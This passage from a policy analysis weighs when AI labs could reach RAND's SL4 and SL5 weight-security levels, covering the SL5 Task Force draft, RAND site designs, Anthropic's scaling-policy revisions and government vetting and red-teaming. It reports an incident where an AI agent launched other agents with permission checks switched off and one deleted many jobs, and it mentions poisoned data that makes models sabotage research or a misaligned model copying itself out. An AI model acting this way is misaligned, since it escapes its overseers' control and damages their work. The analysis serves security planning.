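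An adversary can also lengthen lead times deliberately. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report whose authors expect deliveries of generators and transformers from China to slow "mysteriously" if China believes the United States is close to superintelligence. A plan based on today's delivery times would then fall behind when the lab most needed the site.

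### Staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level below and visiting technicians, needs a top-level employee beside them throughout. A zone that operates around the clock must be covered 168 hours a week, so filling two posts takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting the extra staff needed to cover holidays and escort visitors.

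Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the company may check it only against sources lawfully open to private employers. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. Top-level staff repeat the screening every 13 months, accept intensive monitoring and agree to restrictions on later jobs. A lab that waited until it had decided to activate SL5 before it started hiring investigators, writing contracts and getting legal advice would struggle to have enough approved people six months later.

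Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much employee monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, or how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard. Many leading labs are in California, so a lawsuit or a new law could delay staffing even if the building and chips were ready.

### Unanswered questions that could move the date

Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available "in time for deployment". A missed tapeout would mean waiting for the next chip design, which could delay SL5 by a whole generation. They are also unsure whether the checks on the order of operations will work for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals.

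Researchers in an office reach the isolated network over encrypted lines. The draft requires these lines to use two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic, but nobody has established whether this would stop a top state over long distances. If it wouldn't, a lab might have to bring its researchers to the data centre.

Screening incoming data is the hardest task to schedule. An attacker can hide material in training data or code that later makes a model sabotage research or help steal weights. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks, and to have people review anything the checks flag. But Thiergart and colleagues state that no available method reliably detects such material from a sophisticated attacker, and that fully addressing the threat will require research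 breakthroughs. RAND's benchmark excludes anything that depends on such research. A lab can meet the Task Force's requirement on time by isolating the data and funding research, yet still be vulnerable to the attack.

The list will probably grow, because this first version contains no measures specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to address that threat in later revisions. They also leave it to the lab's own security chief to certify the building, so a lab under pressure to meet a date could declare itself ready. They ask whether such self-certification means much compared with government approval.

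### RAND's site for running models

A site that only runs finished models avoids several of these problems. In RAND's design for such a site, data diodes separate the compartments. A data diode is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards. The site needs at least one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. The outgoing diode could still carry pieces of the weights, so the formally verified rules for what may cross it are very important.

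In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, engineers start with the site's purpose and work down to the circuits, including only the features the purpose requires. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) recommend a similar order for protecting an AI data centre from a state. They would first decide which losses the site must prevent and let that guide the design. They contrast this with starting from a list of threats and using technical controls to assess an existing design. The Task Force's draft is a list of controls, though it also prescribes an architecture. A lab that begins with a new, minimal design has fewer parts to verify, but it can't reuse much of what it already has.

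RAND considers such a site possible with existing technology, although in 2024 it had ruled out SL5 for the time being. Its view changed mostly because the task is narrower. The 2024 benchmark was for a developer that also trains models and constantly changes its code. The building holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers, so it largely replaces the sealed device that RAND could not find in 2024. The site may also depend less than the Task Force's plan on chips with built-in defenses, since hardly anyone gets near the chips.

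RAND's statement is about whether the technology exists, and its summary gives no estimate in months for the detailed design or the prototypes. The design supports an earlier date for a pilot like Nevo's, but not for a lab's training and research, for which the Task Force requires the enclaves, the special chips and the vetted researchers.

### Who would pay for it and follow it

Neither plan obliges anyone to build anything. The Task Force had grown to about 100 people on its technical side by March 2026. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's security chief and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who had also advised RAND on its 2024 study. Their involvement suggests that the requirements reflect how labs work, but it doesn't commit their companies, and according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

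Optionality is also hard to fund, because a lab would have to buy shielded buildings and special chips years before it knew whether it would ever switch SL5 on, while its competitors spent the same money on computing power. In her talk, Thiergart suggested that governments reward labs for reaching SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Without such incentives, a lab may prefer to wait, and then it won't be able to switch to SL5 in six months when it needs to.

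Some of the work has started. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a 2026 page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, announces a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs "this year". It describes Thiergart's team, now a separate organisation called Security Level 5, as already prototyping mock data centres. One project is to measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down. The result could settle an argument that has run since RAND's interviews, and a lab would want it before committing to a full-scale site.

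The page also says that labs will need the technology in one to two years, the same interval Thiergart gave in May 2025. The expected date of need is therefore about a year later, but the target for a finished technical path is still 2028. A mock site can show that the design works and how much it reduces productivity. To train at SL5 in 2028, a lab would also need a real site and the chips to fill it, both ordered well before then.

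## What the developers themselves say

The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but each lab will decide whether to build what that requires. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry once AI reaches certain abilities. Its safety policy gives no year for SL4 or SL5, and none of its published, dated security goals refers to a RAND level.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within a few months of that policy's release in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted eleven other companies with such a policy by early 2026. Anthropic doesn't state how many years it needs, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI may have set timelines of their own.

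### A deadline without a date

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect weights against theft by states, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thought such models might need even more. It never defined ASL-4 in detail, but Williams and Freund treat the security part as equivalent to RAND's SL4.

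A lab can make this kind of promise without knowing how long the security work will take. If SL4 takes four years and a lab's model crosses the threshold after three, the lab has to hold the model back for a year to keep its promise. Without the promise, it would use the model that year with weaker security. Anthropic had said it would wait, so it didn't have to estimate the time to ASL-4.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a close race between several labs.

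### SL4 as advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the promise with a table. For each of four dangerous abilities, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. Another lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. SL4 appears only in the industry column, for two of the abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the wording about SL4 but defines the abilities more precisely:

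| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical or biological weapons: AI can stand in for one of the few hundred top specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses of its models | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Automated research: AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or probably helps to double the pace of AI progress | "Moonshot" security research and close monitoring of all AI development | Roughly SL4, matched to the strongest plausible attackers |

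A doubled pace means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms normally combine to bring a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft.

The recommendation for automated research is that a developer should be able to argue that no one, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. SL4 may not be enough, because it is meant to stop only states' standard operations, and Fist and colleagues expect a model that can do AI research by itself to be a high-priority target. Version 2.2 explicitly allowed for a level above ASL-4 at this point. Anthropic now names only SL4, though it wants the defences to match the strongest attackers outside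 a credible safety regime, which could require more than SL4.

Members of such a regime wouldn't count as threats to one another's weights. If the states most able to steal a model joined, a lab would need less security to follow the recommendation. A diplomatic agreement could then shorten the engineering work, provided the states kept to it.

The thresholds can change too. In version 3.0, a model met the weapons threshold if it could significantly help a moderately funded team that had its own experts. In May 2026, Anthropic raised the requirement for the model, which must now be able to replace a scarce specialist, but lowered the requirement for the weapon's damage from a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 to one comparable to it. It is hard to tell whether models will meet the revised threshold earlier or later, and anyone who had estimated a date for SL4 from the February text would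 have to redo the estimate.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, the lower of its two research thresholds at the time. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

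### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that meets the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

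A lab in a close race with less careful rivals is in neither situation. In such a race, Anthropic would be free to run an automated researcher with its weights protected at ASL-3, although it recommends roughly SL4 for such a model. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

Anthropic has also committed to making a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. An SL4 training site at OpenAI or Google might therefore lead Anthropic to build one sooner, but if every lab made its next step depend on the others, none would have to act first. Williams and Freund point out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might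 use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops development to improve its security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Ladish made a similar point about cost in 2024.

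Anthropic also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected and saw little appetite for AI safety rules in the US government. It cited RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" as evidence of how hard the higher levels are for one company to reach.

The RAND citation is a good reason not to promise SL5 alone, but a weaker reason to stop promising SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The Institute for Progress thought in 2025 that targeted investment would probably produce an SL4 data centre within a few years. In May 2025 Anthropic described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have changed its mind about the engineering by February 2026, but its argument then was mostly about competition, and a lab could still think SL4 is possible while refusing to pay for it alone.

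Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about which models Anthropic releases. The company promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides what counts as a good argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He thought readers had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments.

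Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they accepted the argument that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Still, they thought the old promise meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. They suggested that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its published safety goals, which include security, and thought this would have been fairly cheap.

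Mowshowitz's criticism is largely right about SL4. No decision about a model depends on reaching that level, except in the two situations in which Anthropic would wait. Karnofsky's reply shows that the old commitment was less binding than it looked, but it doesn't offer a new one. A minimum budget of the kind Williams and Freund proposed would have helped outsiders judge the timeline if it had set a separate amount for security, because they could at least have seen whether the slow work had started.

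### The dated goals

Anthropic publishes its dated plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which version 3.0 introduced. The goals are public targets that the company grades itself on, and it is free to change them. Those for security and internal monitoring have developed as follows:

| Goal | Target date | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
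| List what an extremely secure research environment needs, with preliminary costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve a strong majority of a list of key security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new items |

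The last and broadest goal, which Anthropic calls "leveling up across the board", is what it describes as major hardening of its internal systems against theft of the weights and tampering with training. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of computing platforms, because it is building more sites of its own, and kept the target date of July 2027. It has removed some details from the public version of the Roadmap, so outsiders can't compare the full list of improvements with RAND's benchmarks. Achieving most of the list by that date might bring Anthropic well into SL4 or only complete SL3.

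The second goal in the table is the closest to SL5. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the archive of finished and replaced targets, already listed a "mock secure research environment" among the candidate projects. It would simulate, on a very small scale, isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security, to show how much these measures slow researchers down. The company chose this project and the checking of answers, but not two other candidates that matter for the higher levels: a study of confidential computing for all its research and a pilot of continuous staff vetting. It may have pursued those two elsewhere.

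Anthropic wants to check which weights produced an answer as a defence against intruders who secretly alter or replace a model. This does little against theft, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't alter them. Only one of the two projects therefore bears directly on RAND's levels.

### Doubts about isolated networks

On 5 May 2026 Anthropic postponed the inventory by four and a half months so that staff could work on general hardening. It added that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

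This is the closest Anthropic comes to a time estimate for SL5. RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps the weights on an isolated network, so if the doubts are justified, the company is unlikely to run its research at SL5 until some time between May 2027 and May 2028 at the earliest. The doubts are evidence against Dean's forecast of SL5 in December 2027, but are easier to reconcile with the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. However, Anthropic based them on initial discussions and planned the inventory partly to get a firmer view.

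Anthropic reported that by October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also looked for the systems that would take longest to change before it could work without outside connections, and had begun using some of the controls on its list day to day. It had not concentrated on physical security, so the experiment provides little evidence about the shielded buildings in the Task Force's draft.

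Anthropic also plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". This fits RAND's conclusion that a secure site for running models needs no new technology. Training and research are harder to isolate, and the October update doesn't mention whether the company still doubts it can isolate them within two years.

Anthropic's update gives no figures for costs or timelines, although the goal included a preliminary analysis of both. If Anthropic completed that analysis, it has an internal estimate, based on its own systems, of how long at least some SL5 measures would take. Such an estimate would be more informative than any published so far, but Anthropic has a reason to keep it private, because an attacker could use it to learn which gaps will stay open longest.

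Anthropic has a mixed record of meeting its own dates. It planned about six weeks for the inventory and took about six months. It had moved staff to other work and built more than it first planned, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the original task was. The delay does show how easily more urgent jobs can displace long-term security work, even at a company that has announced a date for it. Anthropic met another goal almost three months early. That goal was automated testing of its safeguards against people tricking its models into helping with biological weapons, and it was mainly a software project that didn't require waiting for buildings or chips.

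### The threshold may arrive first

Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It describes the threshold at which it recommends SL4 in nearly the same words. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by early 2027, but the examples it gives of those goals don't include the general hardening, which isn't due until July.

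If the early date is right, Anthropic will cross the threshold within months, with no announced plan to be at SL4 by then. Outsiders put the company at around SL3 in 2026. It would have perhaps three or four months to reach SL4, while RAND allowed about a year for a list of urgent measures that mostly belong to lower levels. A later threshold would leave more time, but the Roadmap contains no SL4 goal.

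A capability threshold sets the point at which security should be ready, so it can't be used as an estimate of when it will be. When that point arrives depends on AI progress. A faulty chip or a delayed building permit can delay the security without changing the threshold. Unless a developer promises to wait, nothing ensures that the security will be ready when its models reach the threshold.

### What Anthropic discloses about its present level

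Anthropic narrowed what its ASL-3 standard covers in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access, so a lab can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. Ladish's forecast of SL3 therefore gets less support from the activation of ASL-3 than the matching numbers suggest.

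The definition of an insider also matters for labs that rent their computers. In an online discussion of the policy, a critic inferred that senior executives at Anthropic's cloud partners might count as having authorised access, in which case ASL-3 would not cover theft by them. Someone from Anthropic replied that, as far as they knew, its protection did cover partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The same person thought Anthropic was broadly meeting its standard, but said the decision wasn't theirs and they didn't know all the details.

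Anthropic is more direct in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the 186-page document, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not states that attack with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic knows its own systems, so the admission is good evidence that it has not reached SL5, and probably not SL4 either. Its statement about competitors is closer to an informed opinion, because it can't inspect their defences in the same way.

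The summary lists ten measures that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved programs, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several resemble items in RAND's benchmarks. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so a reader can't tell how completely it applies any one measure.

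Some reported incidents show how far Anthropic was from the complete records it wants by January 2027. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. ai.rud.is points out that the deletion revealed the problem and the monitoring did not. A spy who copied data would have left less obvious damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but in August its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

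Anthropic also expects defence to get harder. Its models run on new computers from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. It has also made it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. A lab could complete every item on its July 2027 list and be no safer against a state than it was a year earlier. This may be why Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its measures but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a promise to reach SL4 would have to assure a specific level of effectiveness.

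Security is a legitimate reason for much of this reticence, and Anthropic cites both security and protecting its intellectual property as reasons for its redactions. The company also sells its models to businesses and governments that might not like to hear how many years it will remain vulnerable to foreign spies. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes. All full-time employees may read the complete Roadmap, so a foreign intelligence service with one informant among them could probably learn what the public version leaves out.

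Anthropic has committed to publishing a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Each report has to discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether the company meets the standards it recommends for them. If Anthropic announces that its AI can automate research, it will also have to explain how its weight security compares with SL4. It must bring in an outside reviewer either if a report covers a model past that threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. Until then, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework".

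## Why analysts think SL5 needs government help

Many analysts conclude that SL5 needs government help, but for different reasons. Some think companies lack the powers and knowledge to build it, while others think companies could build it but won't pay for it. Ladish added that a company with SL5 in place couldn't tell whether it worked. Anthropic dropped its old promise mainly because it thought one careful company couldn't bear the cost of the higher levels alone.

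People often conflate these claims. RAND's remark that labs would probably need help from the national security community was about ability, while 63 percent of participants in Dean's workshop accepted a poll statement that combined ability with willingness. Each problem needs a different remedy. A company that lacks knowledge needs access to government secrets, one that has no reason to pay for security needs a law or a subsidy, and one that can't test its defences needs very skilled attackers. A government can probably lend out a team of attackers much sooner than it can pass a law.

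### What companies can't do themselves

Counterintelligence is the clearest example. A company can watch its own network, but it can't legally spy on a foreign intelligence service to learn its plans. In his proposal for the Institute for Progress, Nevo wanted US agencies to collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI systems and to speed up security clearances so that key people in industry could see that intelligence.

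Such sharing doesn't always help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, drew on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some interviewees said that the information agencies share is often of little practical use, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. One complained that agencies shared technical details firms could find themselves, when executives needed to know how seriously foreign states were targeting them.

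*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that companies' ignorance of states' attack methods also affects what they build. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data centre builders. They concluded that states' real methods are more advanced than labs, chip designers or data centre firms can know. A former military security specialist told them that no AI chip counts as secure against states unless the NSA or the CIA helped to design it.

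Their main example is the faint radio signals, sounds and vibrations that computers give off. Some researchers have argued that these carry too little data for a spy to copy a model's weights, though a spy might pick up an encryption key. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract the weights directly under certain conditions. They blacked out the passage that leads up to this claim, so readers can't check it. They describe a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its power consumption, but that is far less information than the weights of a frontier model. If they are right, a lab that relies on public research will design its shielding for a weaker attack than some states can carry out.

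Nevo proposes that agencies license or release what they know about suppressing such signals and preventing tampering. Some of this knowledge is already available, since the SL5 Task Force could base its shielding rules on those of the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside government can judge how much the rest would add.

Companies also depend on the state for protection against armed attack. Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that you eventually need "people with guns", because network security is useless if someone can walk in and carry off the hard drives. A company can hire armed guards, as RAND's SL5 benchmark requires, but it can't expect them to hold off another country's special forces for long.

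In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. This attack would be sabotage and wouldn't give anyone the weights. It is also limited evidence that companies can't protect themselves, because one operator thought simple, cheap additions would stop the cheapest versions of the attack. The owner mainly lacked information, which it got from former officials, and any company can hire them. However, former officials can't share classified methods, and their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

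The law limits how thoroughly a company can vet its staff. Mitch and colleagues note that California bans questions about criminal history on initial job applications. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on stricter background checks without fear of lawsuits. Aschenbrenner points out in *Situational Awareness* that only a government can threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. People who steal commercial secrets already face some of this threat. US authorities arrested a Google engineer for stealing AI code, a case Aschenbrenner himself cites as an example of espionage.

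Mitch and colleagues describe three ways in which the government could help with vetting:

- It could give lab staff in sensitive roles full security clearances and monitor them continuously, but only if they are US citizens.
- It could investigate particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, and leave the hiring decision to the lab. This might work for foreign staff too, but agencies would need new legal powers.
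- It could check names against security databases and tell the lab only whether each person passed.

Chemical plants once used this kind of name check, and it found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A watchlist is less useful when a foreign service recruits a researcher with a clean record who already works at the lab.

The argument that labs can't do this alone applies mostly to SL5. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that SL5 requires industry and government to work together, while SL4 and lower levels don't. A lab at SL3 can therefore do a lot before it needs help that only a government can provide.

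### Why companies may not pay for it

Nevo argued that a company suffers only part of the harm when someone breaks into its systems. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door in a model to use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't change. Like Ladish, he expected a company that spends more on security than its competitors to fall behind.

Aschenbrenner compared this disadvantage with the country's gain. If security slows a lab by 10 percent, the lab may fall behind other American labs. But if every lab accepts the delay, the country keeps 90 percent of its normal progress as a lead over its rivals, whereas it keeps no lead if thieves take everything. On his assumptions, security is worth the delay for the country if it prevents the theft of more than a tenth of the progress. In practice the threshold is higher, because no defence stops every theft.

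Harris and Harris want the government to pay for security directly, since investors have little reason to. They quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the company's leaders understood the danger but expected at most a light punishment for poor security, whereas they could lose everything by falling behind in the race. He said this was only a guess about their motives. Another former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the weights of the company's best model. He said staff had reported both flaws and management had left them unrepaired for months.

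Labs have good reasons of their own to protect their weights. These may well be enough to get a lab to SL3, as Ladish expected, but they are much weaker for SL5, which costs far more and protects against harm that falls largely on other people. As reasons labs might manage without government help, Mitch and colleagues point out that weights are valuable property, that a theft would damage a lab's reputation, and that many labs are rich and technically skilled. Several have published security commitments. Brundage also thought labs could protect weights against sophisticated states at an acceptable cost.

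A government doesn't need any special skill in security to change these incentives, because it can pay companies or impose rules on them. Mitch and colleagues studied existing rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, hospitals and other industries and worked out four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| A law enforced by a new government institute | All developers of high-risk models | SL3 measures for most, and results at about SL3 to SL4 for the most powerful models |
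| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to supply federal agencies | Anything from SL1 to SL5, depending on how sensitive the agency's data are |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Probably lenient, to attract members |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Improvements in particular areas |

Even the strictest of these would not make commercial labs reach SL5. Only developers whose models handle Secret or Top Secret government data would need it, and they could build a separate SL5 system for that work. A separate system would do little to protect a model that the developer also sold to the public, because a thief would target the less secure copy.

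The proposed fines might not be enough either. For critical violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, with a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A lab in a close race might prefer to pay the fines rather than comply, and the proposed power to halt its training runs would probably deter it more.

### Why a lab can't test SL5 by itself

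A lab usually tests its defences by hiring people to break in. Ladish doubted that such tests could show whether a lab had reached SL5, because state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers and can do things that would be crimes for anyone else. They can place spies among the staff, threaten people, or break into a supplier that the lab doesn't control.

Waiting for signs of a real theft isn't a good test either. According to the indictment Aschenbrenner quotes, the Google engineer pasted source code into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. Aschenbrenner, who thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, thinks the engineer was caught only because he then drew attention to himself by starting prominent companies in China.

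Government red teams can use classified intelligence to imitate a particular country's hackers. Their tests also last longer. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month operation by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) against another federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. The government already offers such tests free to defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators, and could extend the offer to AI labs.

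Failing such a test would show that a lab wasn't at SL5, but passing would be much weaker evidence that it was. RAND's OC5 attackers have about 1,000 people and several years, so an eight-month test by a much smaller team is closer to an SL4 attack. Nevo's quarterly exercises would provide more evidence over time, and RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim, not proof.

Government help also faces practical obstacles. Government red teams are short of staff and in heavy demand from the military, and CISA lost some of its red team in early 2025. Labs may not want officials inside their networks, since they would see trade secrets and might report weaknesses to regulators. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the red team tells the lab's defenders about each step as it happens. These exercises build trust and help the defenders learn, but they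 are a poor test of whether the defenders would notice a secret attack.

### Governments have lost secrets too

In the best-known failure, Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, including forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish explained that the theft also exposed CIA officers posing as diplomats. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, so Chinese analysts could look for diplomats who were missing from the stolen database.

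If the government vetted AI lab researchers in the same way, it would create another collection of blackmail material, about the people who can access the weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole these records would know which researchers to approach first.

Ladish's other examples include the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. China stole many of them by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others. The NSA and the FBI have also been hacked. The NSA also had secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had copied large numbers of them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) includes an interview with Anne Neuberger, who was the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks. The NSA responded by treating every employee as a possible risk and requiring two people to approve sensitive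 actions. RAND's benchmarks contain similar measures, so labs can adopt at least these without government help.

These breaches show that government control doesn't guarantee security, but not that companies do better. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the government's imperfect record but said that states regularly hack Microsoft too. In one case, Russian hackers stole its executives' emails and government emails it hosted.

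Ladish thought that the government had the best attackers, while many of the best defenders worked at companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The government can't match their pay, and it understands AI systems less well. He therefore wanted a partnership, but admitted he had no clear plan for one. The specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed mostly agreed, and even those inside government doubted that the government could run an AI project day to day. It would be sensible for agencies to supply intelligence and test attacks while company engineers build the defences.

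### Clearances and compartments

Government methods may also be too slow for AI work. A standard background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, and Mitch and colleagues report a substantial backlog at the agency that handles clearances. The number of foreign researchers adds to the difficulty. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born outside the United States.

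Thiergart thought that the strict compartments of secret government programmes, in which people learn only what their task requires, would reduce labs' productivity too much. She wanted to treat people as assets if they wished to work for the United States and could pass a new kind of screening. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, also doubted that top engineers would move to a remote site. He told AI Frontiers that they would join a startup instead.

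Nevo replied in the same article that SL5 doesn't require a whole lab to work in sealed rooms. Most lab work needs no direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He conceded that most people in those groups would be unhappy about the rules.

His answer is convincing if the goal is only to protect weights. Clearing 50 or 100 people is manageable, and a lab can do it while builders and chip makers are still working, so even a one-year check need not delay a three-year project. His answer is less convincing if the lab also wants to protect its research methods or move its automated research onto an isolated network, because many more people would then need clearance and new staff would have to wait months to start.

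Harris and Harris think the current process for Top Secret clearances is poor as well as slow. It doesn't use a lot of public information, and an investigator may miss a criminal record from a county where the applicant used to live. They recommend a better process for private companies and a large expansion of an existing programme that gives foreign scientists limited access to classified work at US national laboratories. Designing a new process also takes time, and none of these authors estimates how much.

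### Whether government help would be enough

Some people who want government involvement doubt it would be enough. Aschenbrenner's unnamed security expert thought something close to a government project could cut China's chance of stealing the weights to a single-digit percentage. A 5 percent chance would be a large improvement, but about one such project in twenty would still lose its weights.

A former Mossad operative told Harris and Harris that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 is. A cyber operative they quote thought the government could do it, but only as a "mega-project", and knew of no other ultra-secure project of that size that needed so much specialised equipment. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. Harris and Harris accept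 that this would take years and that security has to be balanced against speed.

These analysts don't believe that anyone can build an impenetrable data centre, even with government help. They want defences good enough to reveal who was responsible for any attack that would disable a data centre, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. They also want US agencies to operate against foreign intelligence services and rival AI projects from the start, which they admit could lead to escalation.

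Retaliation is more likely to deter sabotage than theft. The victim may never discover a theft, which is much harder to notice than a data centre shutdown, and retaliation can't take back a copied model. The offensive part of their plan would therefore do more to protect the buildings than the weights.

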